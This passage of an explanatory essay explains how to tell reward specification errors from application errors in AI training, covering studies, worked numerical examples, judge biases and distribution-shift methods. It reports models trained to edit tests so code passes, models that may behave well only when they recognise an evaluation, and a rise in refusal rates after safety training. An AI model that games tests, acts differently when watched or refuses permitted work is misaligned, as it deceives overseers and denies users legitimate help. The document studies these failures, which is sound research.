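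Both of the early copy's rates were well below its rate before it read any documents. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more salient, whichever party favoured it. The gap between the two versions is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

The researchers validated the test on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test identified the right party every time. On the three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had moved towards users.

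A further check used two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Their training rewarded any program that passed its tests, so they learned to edit the tests. The average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in the gpt-oss-120b version, but only from 2 to 15 in the Kimi K2.5 version, which fits Redwood's impression that the Kimi model had a weaker tendency to cheat. These figures are for the choice between loops and comprehensions on short Python problems, and the Kimi result didn't hold on every set of tasks. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the gpt-oss-120b version seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

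A large grader gap doesn't show that a reward was sound. Redwood's models were trained on a reward with an obvious specification error, which gave credit for edited tests. A sound reward could also produce reward-seeking, because a model that aims to satisfy a sound grader earns full marks. In that case, the model's later misbehaviour would be an application error, and more varied training cases might not fix it, since the model could score well on those too.

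The test is also difficult to run. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies for each saved version of o3 on the style questions alone, and they revised their documents many times before the method worked reliably. A company that found no gap in its own model couldn't easily tell whether the model wasn't reward-seeking or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. Another limitation is that the upward trend comes from a single training run.

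### Good habits can spread too

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment at OpenAI which found that rewarding good behaviour is an effective way to instil it, though the evidence so far might suggest otherwise. The researchers wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and scored its replies against criteria for each trait. They then compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

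The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations separate from its training data, including tests of deception and cheating on code. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In a stricter version, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, on coding tasks designed to elicit cheating, its score for avoiding it rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

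A model trained on the same trait conversations, but with a reward for general helpfulness, did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, whereas the reward for good traits produced significant improvements on seven. Since the conversations were the same, the difference came from what the reward scored. This is strong evidence that a better reward can have benefits far beyond its training cases.

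The model may now be behaving well for the wrong reasons, since a reward-seeking model would also do well on evaluations if it recognized what they were checking. Jagadeesh and colleagues can't rule this out, though the model also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real user data, which should look less like tests. Measuring the grader gap in both models would help settle the question.

Some of the improvement might also reflect greater caution. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the other model, and its refusal rate in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But in cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

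Both experiments suggest that training can teach a model a habit, good or bad, that extends beyond the scored answers. The programming experiment shows that correct feedback can teach a bad habit, though OpenAI's experiment makes it less likely that this usually happens.

### Changing the prompt instead of the reward

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner call their change of prompt recontextualization. It can also work in the opposite direction. A developer can collect answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, then train the model on them under a prompt that permits it. The model learns to give honest answers even when cheating seems acceptable. This can reduce misbehaviour without changing the reward.

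Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a related method called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to misbehave during training. The model is then less likely to misbehave later without being told to, plausibly because it learns to connect the bad behaviour with the instruction. Højmark and colleagues note that the method can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

These methods also complicate diagnosis, because changing the prompt can reduce misbehaviour whether or not the reward is sound. Suppose the software company's reply-writing model promises refunds that the company won't pay, and stops doing so after the engineers change the training prompt. The reward model may still give false promises its highest score, and the problem could return the next time someone trains on that reward. The engineers should therefore run matched comparisons on the reward model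 even though the replies have improved.

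## Rewards and written rules that are consulted at deployment

Suppose the software company keeps its reward model running after launch and uses best-of-N sampling, sending each customer the highest-scoring of 16 drafted replies. Even if the reward model has no bias, the chosen reply's score will usually be too high.

### Picking the highest of 16 scores

Each score can be split into two parts:

score = true quality + error

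Suppose quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × √2, or about 2.50.

Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they also contribute equally to the top score. The chosen reply has an expected true quality of about 1.25, and the other 1.25 of its score is error. Selection still helps, because a reply picked at random has an expected quality of 0, but only half of the apparent improvement is real.

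*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. A manager who picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. If three projects are all worth 0 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks as the projects' true values move apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart. In that case, the manager picks the best project 73% of the time.

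This affects all replies alike, but it becomes a skew if the reward model's errors are larger for some kinds of reply than for others. Suppose the model scores eight familiar replies perfectly. Another eight are unfamiliar and equally good on average, but errors make their scores twice as spread out as the familiar replies' scores. An unfamiliar reply then gets the top score about 86% of the time. This is bad for customers because the top-scoring unfamiliar reply has an average quality of 0.71, compared with 1.42 for the top-scoring familiar one. An audit of average errors would not detect the problem, since the average error is zero for both kinds.

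Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it, and moving unreliable estimates further. Here, that means leaving the familiar scores alone and dividing the unfamiliar ones by four, after which a familiar reply wins 86% of the time. If all the scores are equally unreliable, the adjustment doesn't change the winner, but it gives the company a realistic estimate of the reply's quality. To make the adjustment, however, the company has to know how large the errors are, and it knows least about unfamiliar replies.

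An engineer can find out how much of an apparent gain comes from selection by having clerks, or a second reward model trained on different labels, rescore the winning replies. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, the average in the first example will fall from 2.50 to 1.25.

The individual scoring mistakes are specification errors, but they are random and create a systematic skew only when the company always picks whatever scores highest. The company can therefore reduce the skew by improving the reward model or by changing how it uses the scores.

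### When more selection makes replies worse

With errors like these, drafting more replies always improves the expected quality of the winner, though less than its score suggests. With real reward models, drafting more can eventually make the winner worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an early study at OpenAI, measured this decline. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, used the small models to select answers, and scored those answers with the gold model. As they selected from more answers, the gold score first rose and then fell.

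For best-of-n sampling, they found that the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

KL again measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, choosing from 16 answers gives a gold score of about 0.99. The score peaks at 1.25 with around 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 by 60,000, so most of the benefit comes early. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

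The fall matters for diagnosis because ordinary noise can't explain it. If errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model misjudging answers unlike its training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

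The company could test its system by drafting 4, 16, 64 and 256 replies to the same messages and having clerks rate the highest-scoring reply from each set. If the clerks' ratings rise more slowly than the scores, noise alone may explain this. If the ratings start to fall, the reward model probably has a fault that selection exposes, although unusually extreme noise could also cause this.

More recent work asks how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat answers as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed

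σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons in the training data, p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and K is the limit on KL. If K is the smaller term, more selection can help. Once the data term is smaller, only more comparisons can raise the limit on the gain, and they raise it slowly. If the gain were proportional to √ln M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

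They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and three much smaller reward models, choosing from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best gold score at each data size closely followed √ln M, which accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. But ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its slow growth.

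Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested their law with human preferences. In both studies, a gold model supplied the labels and evaluated the results, so neither study measured the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. A company that relied on these curves could still select for its labellers' mistakes.

### Rewards for objects a robot has never seen

Selection does the most damage where a reward's scores are least reliable, and a learned reward can become unreliable in a new setting. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes two ways this happens to robots that learn from demonstrations. A robot shown how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop may learn a reward for avoiding laptops, when the person wanted it to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage. A robot may also learn the right preference for the objects in training but give arbitrary scores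 to new ones. For example, a reward learned from packing a paintbrush may give a meaningless score to packing modelling clay, although both are art supplies.

Amin and colleagues call the first problem misspecification and the second misgeneralization. Both are specification errors at deployment, because a robot that followed the reward perfectly would still misbehave.

GIFT keeps the learned reward and changes what it scores. A language model compares demonstrations that the person preferred with others that they didn't, then writes down the likely intent, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets a new object, the language model uses this intent to match it with a training object that had the same role, or labels it a distractor. The robot then scores the translated scene:

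new score of a plan = old reward of the plan after translation

The plan "put the clay in the bag" gets the score that the old reward gives to "put the paintbrush in the bag". The right match depends on the person's intent. If they were setting aside painting supplies, watercolours would match the paintbrush but clay wouldn't.

The researchers tested GIFT on four tasks with a simulated robot arm: carrying a mug, sweeping items away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. They used over 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. They measured how often the translated reward favoured the movement a person would prefer from a pair. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or with a language model that didn't know the intent. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7%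 on the other two.

Matching by appearance or description failed because a toothbrush resembles a paintbrush more than clay does. The researchers let these methods use the correct answers to choose a similarity cut-off, but no cut-off could put the objects in the right order. On a physical robot arm, GIFT also scored packing the clay and storing an iPhone higher than handling irrelevant objects.

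However, the language model's statement of intent may be too broad or too narrow, and GIFT has no way to act cautiously under uncertainty. The robot in "Inverse Reward Design" had the opposite weakness, since it avoided anything unfamiliar, including gold. GIFT also depended on accurate written descriptions of every object, which a robot in a real kitchen may not have. But an engineer can read the stated intent and correct it. An engineer who reads "pack brushes" has found a specification error without examining the reward's numbers.

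### Rules that don't settle the case

A company can also write its rules out in full and have a language model read them with each case. If the model makes a mistake, an engineer can give the same text and case to several careful readers. If they disagree about the right answer, or find that two rules conflict, the text is at fault. If they agree on an answer that differs from the model's, the model misapplied the text.

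Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. They generated over 410,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as doing what a user asks and giving sound business advice. One request was for a paragraph, with no caveats, promising the board that moving to the cloud would cut costs by 50%. They gave the requests to 12 models, including five from OpenAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value.

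Three of the 12 models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, then read the Model Spec and judged whether the five OpenAI models had complied. o3 therefore helped to judge its own answers. In a random sample of requests, a majority of judges faulted all five models 1.1% of the time. The rate was 0.7% for requests on which the five models gave similar answers and 9.7% for those on which they differed most. If five very different answers all break a rule, there may be no answer that satisfies every rule, which would be a specification error. For example, some requests could serve either research or harm. Refusing them broke the rule to assume good intentions, while answering them broke safety rules.

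Agreement among models is harder to interpret. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between factual accuracy and the Model Spec's instruction to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. But they point out that the Spec includes a similar case, in which the model should write a tobacco company's business plan without raising moral concerns. If the vaccine request should be handled the same way, all five models made the same error in applying the Spec, and comparing them with each other couldn't have revealed it.

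The judges often disagreed too. On average, two judges agreed on about 72% of answers. Since they found fault with about 40% of answers, they would have agreed on 52% by chance (0.4² + 0.6²). The usual measure of agreement beyond chance, kappa, is therefore (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted an answer that left them out because everything in it was true, but Claude 4 Sonnet counted the omission as a failure of accuracy. The researchers found that most disagreements came from different readings of the text rather than carelessness.

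The amount of apparent misbehaviour therefore depends heavily on who reads the rules. Of the requests on which the models differed most, all five models failed 9.7% by majority vote of the judges, but 49.4% if one judge's objection counted as a failure.

Engineers can sometimes find a faulty rule without running the system. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a search through 405 rules that produced 13 possible contradictions, five of which the researchers confirmed by hand. In one of the five, a model must obey local law and must also tell users whenever it leaves something out for legal reasons. No behaviour could satisfy both rules if a law forbade the model from mentioning the omission. Most of the 13 candidates were false alarms, so a person still needs to check what such a search finds.

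### Clear rules that models apply unevenly

Other mistakes occur even when the text is clear. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether models can enforce a content policy supplied in the prompt. A common failure was reacting to a keyword without checking who was speaking or whether they agreed with the statement. A model might flag a customer for making a threat when the customer was quoting one they had received. Another was applying an exception because one phrase resembled it, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. These are errors in applying the policy, and rewriting it may not help much if the model isn't using its conditions.

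Rewording a case is a good way to expose this kind of error. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) compared models' behaviour with the safety rules they stated when asked. The two often differed, and compliance with the rules dropped when researchers rephrased harmful requests. But a model's stated rules may not match what its developers trained it to do, so this is better evidence of inconsistency than of a departure from the developers' intentions.

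An even simpler test is to swap the order of two answers. Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better under written criteria. If the model picks the answer shown first both before and after the swap, it has applied the criteria inconsistently, because order has nothing to do with relevance, truthfulness or safety.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that judges favoured the first position on every criterion it tested. When each pair of English answers was shown in both orders, judges chose the first answer both times in 18.9% of comparisons and the second answer both times in 2.2%. The size of the bias varies greatly between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each judge's rate of choosing one position was from 50%, and found a gap of 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models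 generally did better, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 still had gaps of at least five points.

A small overall gap can also hide large errors that cancel out. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 21. But in separate tests of each question, the order of the answers significantly affected both judges on 24 of the 29. A developer should therefore run every comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie, even if the judge looks balanced overall.

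Judges' preference for long answers is harder to classify, because length can matter. Under a rule to prefer the more complete answer, the longer one may deserve to win. If the only criterion is "overall quality", readers could reasonably disagree about how much detail is too much, and the developer should specify this. *PRIMEAPE* offers a cleaner test by looking at pairs that people had rated as equal. When the judges picked a winner in these pairs, they picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, a difference that is hard to explain by the criteria alone, since the judges applied the same ones in every language.

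The classification also changes if the judge supplies rewards for training. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a model trained on a biased judge's scores may learn to exploit the bias instead of giving better answers. A judge that favours long answers despite clear criteria is making an application error, but if a model becomes long-winded from training on that judge's scores, its long-windedness comes from a specification error.

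### Moral dilemmas and the answer "no"

Moral questions often have no agreed rule to apply, which makes a skew harder to recognise. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared four models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 people in the United States. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the results may not hold for current systems.

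In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) reports that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people. They also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. Both patterns appeared again when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas and when they used everyday ones from a Reddit forum.

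The engineer can separate these two habits by asking each question both ways. Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time to "Should I report my colleague?" and 40% of the time to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?". It recommends keeping quiet 80% of the time for the first question and 60% for the second, an average of 70%. Its answer is "no" 60% of the time overall, but would be "no" exactly 50% of the time if its advice were the same for both wordings. The model is therefore biased towards inaction and, separately, towards the word "no".

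The lean towards "no" is an application error under almost any moral rule, because the two questions offer the same choice. The lean towards inaction is less clearly an application error, because many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a developer may want a cautious adviser. If the developer hasn't said how much weight inaction should get, the model's advice breaks no rule, and the specification error would be the gap in the instructions.

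The effects of small changes in format can also look like moral preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about the morality of language models were not valid, because the way researchers presented the options had affected the results.

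Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases. The original model and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Maier told Dolan that training on what companies and users considered good chatbot behaviour had produced the biases, and that asking people to rate answers isn't enough to detect them. One reason may be that a rater usually sees one question at a time. A cautious "no" can look sensible in reply to either wording, so only someone who reads both can see the contradiction.

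The comparison suggests that the problem arose in chatbot training, but doesn't show how. The reward may have favoured "no", or it may have been consistent while the model learned the habit in some other way. An engineer with access to the reward model could check by scoring "yes" and "no" answers to both wordings. If "no" scores higher under both, the reward is at fault. If the reward model scores the same action higher under both, the chatbot's inconsistency is an application error.

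## Measuring how much each error contributes

An engineer may find that the reward is wrong on some tickets and that the sorter departs from its reward on others. The company then needs to know how much harm each fault causes. One way to work this out is to compare the sorter with an imaginary one that follows the reward perfectly.

### Splitting the loss in two

Let J(π) be the total value of what policy π does at deployment, scored by the reward the designers intended. The policy with the highest J is π_best. The policy that does best by the reward they actually specified is π_spec, and the one they deployed is π. The deployed policy's regret is J(π_best) − J(π). Subtracting J(π_spec) and adding it back changes nothing, so

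regret = [J(π_best) − J(π_spec)] + [J(π_spec) − J(π)]

The left-hand bracket is the specification term, which is what the company would lose even if training had worked perfectly. The reward distances described earlier bound this term. The right-hand bracket is the application term, the remaining difference, which arises because the deployed policy isn't the best one for its reward.

Suppose the company builds a second sorter that sends each ticket to an ordinary lane or a fast lane. Of 1,000 tickets, 800 are routine and worth 1 point each in the ordinary lane, and 200 are urgent and worth 5 points each in the fast lane. A ticket in the wrong lane is worth nothing. The reward wrongly scores 50 urgent tickets as routine because the customers wrote politely. The sorter has learned to treat words in capital letters as the sign of urgency, so it misses all 50 polite tickets, catches only 90 of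 the other 150 urgent ones, and sends 40 routine ones to the fast lane.

| Policy | Routine tickets in the right lane | Urgent tickets in the right lane | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| best for the intended reward | 800 | 200 | 1,800 |
| best for the specified reward | 800 | 150 | 1,550 |
| deployed | 760 | 90 | 1,210 |

The company loses 590 points, 250 (42%) from the specification term and 340 (58%) from the application term. The reward accounts for a smaller share of the mistakes, 50 of the 150 misrouted tickets (33%), but all 50 are urgent. Each term's share of the lost points therefore depends on how much more the managers think an urgent ticket matters than any other.

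Correcting the reward would recover the 250 points in the specification term only if the sorter also learned to follow the corrected reward. If clerks relabel the polite tickets as urgent but the retrained sorter still looks for capital letters, the polite tickets will stay in the ordinary lane and the company will gain nothing.

### Mistakes that cancel out

Suppose the sorter sends 20 of the 50 polite tickets to the fast lane by accident, perhaps because they contain product names in capitals. Its value rises by 100 points to 1,310, and the application term falls from 340 to 240. But the sorter now departs from its reward on 120 tickets instead of 100.

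Also scoring the sorter by the specified reward exposes the problem. That reward counts the polite tickets as routine, so its highest possible score is 850 + 5 × 150, or 1,600. The sorter scored 1,260 before the accident, 340 short of that maximum, and scores 1,240 after it, 360 short. The engineer should report both figures, because more training on the same reward would tend to move those 20 tickets back to the ordinary lane and lose the 100 points.

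The application term can be negative. A sorter that sorted every ticket correctly, including the polite ones, would have a specification term of 250 and an application term of −250. The total would be zero, even though the reward would still be wrong and the sorter would still deviate from it.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, avoid this kind of cancellation by judging a model only by its training objective and treating misspecification as a separate problem. They divide a model's shortfall into three parts. Approximation error arises because the model is too limited to express the best solution. Estimation error arises because the training data only approximate the cases at deployment. Optimization error arises because training stops before finding the best fit to those data.

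Suppose the best network of the lane sorter's size would score 1,580 by the specified reward, and the best fit to the sorter's training tickets would score 1,300. The sorter's shortfall of 340 points would then consist of 20 from approximation error, 280 from estimation error and 40 from optimization error. The company should collect better tickets before it buys a larger network.

Approximation and estimation error are never negative, but optimization error can be when measured on deployment cases. For example, a network that stops training early may do better on new tickets than one that fits the old tickets perfectly. Maier and colleagues write that all three parts are at least zero, which is true of their sum but not of each part.

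They also argue that all three parts are nonzero in practice, however good the objective is. If so, a deployed system will nearly always show some application error when judged by its own reward, and finding that error doesn't show that it caused much of the damage.

Optimization error is the easiest to check without knowing the best policy. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, the size of the gradient at the end of training bounds this error. A large gradient means training was still changing the model when it stopped. A small gradient is less conclusive because the analysis compares the model with a point where training would settle, and that point may not be the best policy.

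### Ties and unknown best policies

The split assumes that all of the specified reward's best policies are worth the same. Suppose the reward gives the polite tickets the same score in either lane, perhaps because the clerks never labelled them. One best policy then sends all 50 to the fast lane and is worth 1,800 points, while another sends them to the ordinary lane and is worth 1,550. Using the second policy as π_spec instead of the first raises the specification term from 0 to 250 and lowers the application term from 590 to 340.

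Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a situation distinguishing even if only one of the tied policies does badly by the true goal. An engineer following their example would choose the worst of the tied policies and attribute all 250 points to the specification. Choosing the best would attribute the same points to training, for failing to find a good policy that the reward allowed. Since the choice depends on the earlier disagreement about under-specification, it is more honest to report the range.

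The problem is harder when nobody knows the best policy. The engineer can find the best lane for each ticket from its label, but a chatbot's replies have no such labels. A common substitute is the best result achieved so far, but using it can assign error to the wrong term. Suppose the engineer retrains the lane sorter five times on the same reward, and the best copy is worth 1,450 points. Using that copy as π_spec gives a specification term of 350 and an application term of 240. Of those 350 points, 100 come from imperfect training, but the calculation attributes them to the reward.

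For language models trained with the β penalty, the best policy has the known form used earlier in the refund example, with the starting model's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. If J includes the penalty too, taking logarithms and rearranging leads to a result in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026):

J(π_best) − J(π) = β · average of KL(π ‖ π_best)

This holds for any policy, so the engineer can use it for both π_spec and the deployed model. Suppose a message has only two possible replies, an honest one and a false promise, and the starting model gives each half the time. The intended reward favours the honest reply by 1 point, the specified reward favours the false promise by 1 point, and β is 1. The best policy is then honest 73% of the time and π_spec 27% of the time, which makes the specification term 0.46. If training barely changes the model, it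 stays honest about half the time. Its total regret is then only 0.12, so the application term is −0.34. The term is negative because the model failed to learn a bad reward, which leaves customers better off than if training had succeeded.

With real replies, the rescaling is difficult because it requires a sum over everything the model could write. An engineer can estimate the sum from a sample, but rare replies with high scores may dominate it. The false refund was such a reply, and a sample of 100 would probably miss it. The estimate of π_spec would then look just like the starting model, and the engineer would find no specification error.

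### Changed cases and changed answers

Many systems work acceptably at launch and get worse later. An engineer can then ask how much of the decline comes from a different mix of cases and how much from changes in the right answers. Answering this narrower question doesn't require a best policy.

Suppose 10% of the messages the original ticket sorter receives concern invoices, and it gets 20% of those and 2% of the rest wrong. A year later, invoices make up 40% of messages. Fake invoices have become common, and the managers have decided that suspicious ones should go to security. The invoice messages read much as they did before, but the sorter now gets 35% of them wrong. Its overall error rate has risen from 3.8% to 15.2%, an increase of 11.4 percentage points.

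Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, begin with a standard way of dividing such a rise. It changes the mix first and the answers second:

effect of changed cases = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × old error rate

effect of changed answers = sum over groups of new share × (new error rate − old error rate)

With the new mix and the old error rates, the sorter would get 9.2% of messages wrong (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20%). The mix therefore accounts for 5.4 points and the changed answers for the other 6.0.

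The result is different if the answers change first. With the old mix and the new error rates, the overall rate would be 5.3%, so changed answers would account for only 1.5 points and the mix for 9.9. Changed answers raise the overall rate more when invoices are common, and this combined effect is counted under whichever cause changes second. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, address this by averaging each cause's contribution over every possible order, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value.

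*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents DISDE, a method that measures the effect of changed answers on a mix that the old and new data share. A group with old share p and new share q has a weight in this mix proportional to pq/(p + q), so it counts for little if it was rare in either period. In the example, the shared mix is about 82% other messages and 18% invoices. Moving from the old mix to the shared one adds 1.5 points, the changed answers add 2.7, and moving from the shared mix to the new one adds 7.2.

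| Method | Points from changed cases | Points from changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| cases change first | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| answers change first | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| average of both orders | 7.65 | 3.75 |
| DISDE | 8.7 | 2.7 |

All four rows describe the same sorter, but the larger cause is not the same in every row. A statement that "half the decline came from changed answers" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the method used to calculate that share.

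Changed answers suggest that the specification is out of date. The old labels reward sending every invoice message to billing, so a sorter that followed them perfectly would now make mistakes on the fake ones. The engineer can test this by running the old reward on the messages whose answers changed to see whether it still favours billing.

However, the right answer can appear to change because the system lacks some information. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment from census data in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the drop to a change in the right answers, because people who looked alike in the data had different chances of being employed in the two states. Adding education as an input raised the model's accuracy in Maryland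 to 70%. Being employed meant the same thing in both states, so the labels needed no correction.

When a changed mix of cases is the main problem, DISDE's two terms for the mix can help to choose a repair. In another census test, Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. Most of the loss came in the step from the shared mix to the new one, which suggests the model was failing on people it had rarely or never seen. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In a milder version, the training data included all ages but too many young people, and more of the loss came in the step from the old mix to the shared one. Giving more weight to the older people already in the data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

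Some repairs only move the loss from one term to another. Cai and colleagues examined a method for classifying satellite images that trains a network to represent old and new images similarly. The method reduced the loss from changed cases but increased the loss from changed answers. The network did no better on new images than one trained normally.

Neither part of a decline corresponds exactly to a kind of error. If polite customers become more common, the lane sorter gets worse because the mix has changed, but the underlying fault is that the reward has always misjudged them. Dividing up a decline also doesn't explain the original 3.8%, since those errors were there from the start. And the policy itself may have caused the change, which Maier and colleagues call performativity. If customers notice that capital letters get them into the fast lane, many will start using capitals for routine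 questions.

Even with plenty of data, the cause can remain ambiguous. Zhang, Singh and colleagues give an example with two quantities, X and Y, where a model predicts Y as φX. In one world, Y causes X and the average of Y rises from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, X causes Y and the average of X rises by the same amount. The model's average squared error grows by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both worlds, even though the change began in a different quantity. An engineer who sees more alarmed messages and more break-ins has a similar problem. A wave of hacking may have produced the messages, or a new contact form may have encouraged customers to report break-ins that they used to ignore. To find out which, the engineer has to ask someone who knows how the tickets arise.

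### Finding the group where the decline happened

An average can also hide two problems that affect different people. Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, looks for groups in which performance has fallen by more than a chosen amount. It tests separately for declines due to changed cases and declines due to changed answers. If it finds such a group, it tests which of the model's inputs could explain the decline.

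They applied it to a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital unexpectedly. Accuracy fell by 6.1% when the model moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients who can't afford care elsewhere. It fell by 15.4% in one group, which made up 41.8% of the safety-net hospital's patients. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both kinds of change. This suggested that the definition of that input had changed, and they found that the two hospitals had extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test for changed cases no longer found a significant decline in any group.

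This is better evidence than a statistical explanation alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the problem shrank. It also shows how a fault outside both the reward and the training, in this case giving the model a different number under the same name, can look like changed answers.

A second study used a model that predicted public health insurance coverage, first in Nebraska and then in Louisiana. In Louisiana, accuracy fell by 13.7% on average and by 19.4% in the worst-affected group that SHIFT found. Retraining the model for everyone raised its overall score from 69.2 to 73.0, on a scale where guessing gives 50. Updating the model only for that group, using only demographic inputs, raised the overall score to 74.8. The uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update may be small. Retraining for everyone also made predictions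 worse for some people whose predictions had not needed fixing.

SHIFT treats an input as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out. With few cases, many wrong explanations may remain, and someone still has to investigate them, as the researchers did in the hospital records.

### Correcting the reward and the data separately

The most direct way to measure the contribution of each fault is to remove it and train again. Suppose a third version of the sorter sends 40% of politely worded urgent tickets to the ordinary lane. The engineer suspects both the guide, which treats polite messages as less urgent, and the training tickets, in which urgent messages usually contain capitals. The test requires four training runs from the same starting model:

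| | Old training tickets | Corrected training tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward | 40% | 30% |
| Corrected reward | 25% | 5% |

Each figure is the share of polite urgent tickets that the managers judge to have ended up in the wrong lane. In the run that corrects only the tickets, clerks have to label the new ones under the old guide. If they used the new guide, the run would correct both faults, and the comparison couldn't separate their effects.

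Correcting the reward reduces the skew by 15 points if done first (from 40% to 25%) and by 25 points if done after correcting the tickets (from 30% to 5%), an average of 20 points. Correcting the tickets reduces the skew by 10 points if done first and by 20 if done second, an average of 15. The two averages add up to the 35 points that both corrections remove together. The remaining 5 points have some other cause.

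The two corrections remove 35 points when made together, but their separate effects add up to only 25. The extra 10 points arise because each correction works better when the other is also made. Correcting only the reward leaves few polite messages on which to penalize the capital-letter habit, and correcting only the tickets leaves many of the new polite ones with the wrong label.

The right figure depends on the company's decision. If it can make only one repair, it should correct the reward, which gains 15 points, compared with 10 for better tickets. If it has already bought better tickets, it can expect another 25 points from correcting the reward. The average of 15 and 25, which is 20, is a fair way to divide responsibility, but it doesn't predict the result of any repair the company could make. This test is close to Ngo's proposal to ask how much the rewards would have had to change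 to prevent a failure, but it uses a training run instead of a hypothetical question.

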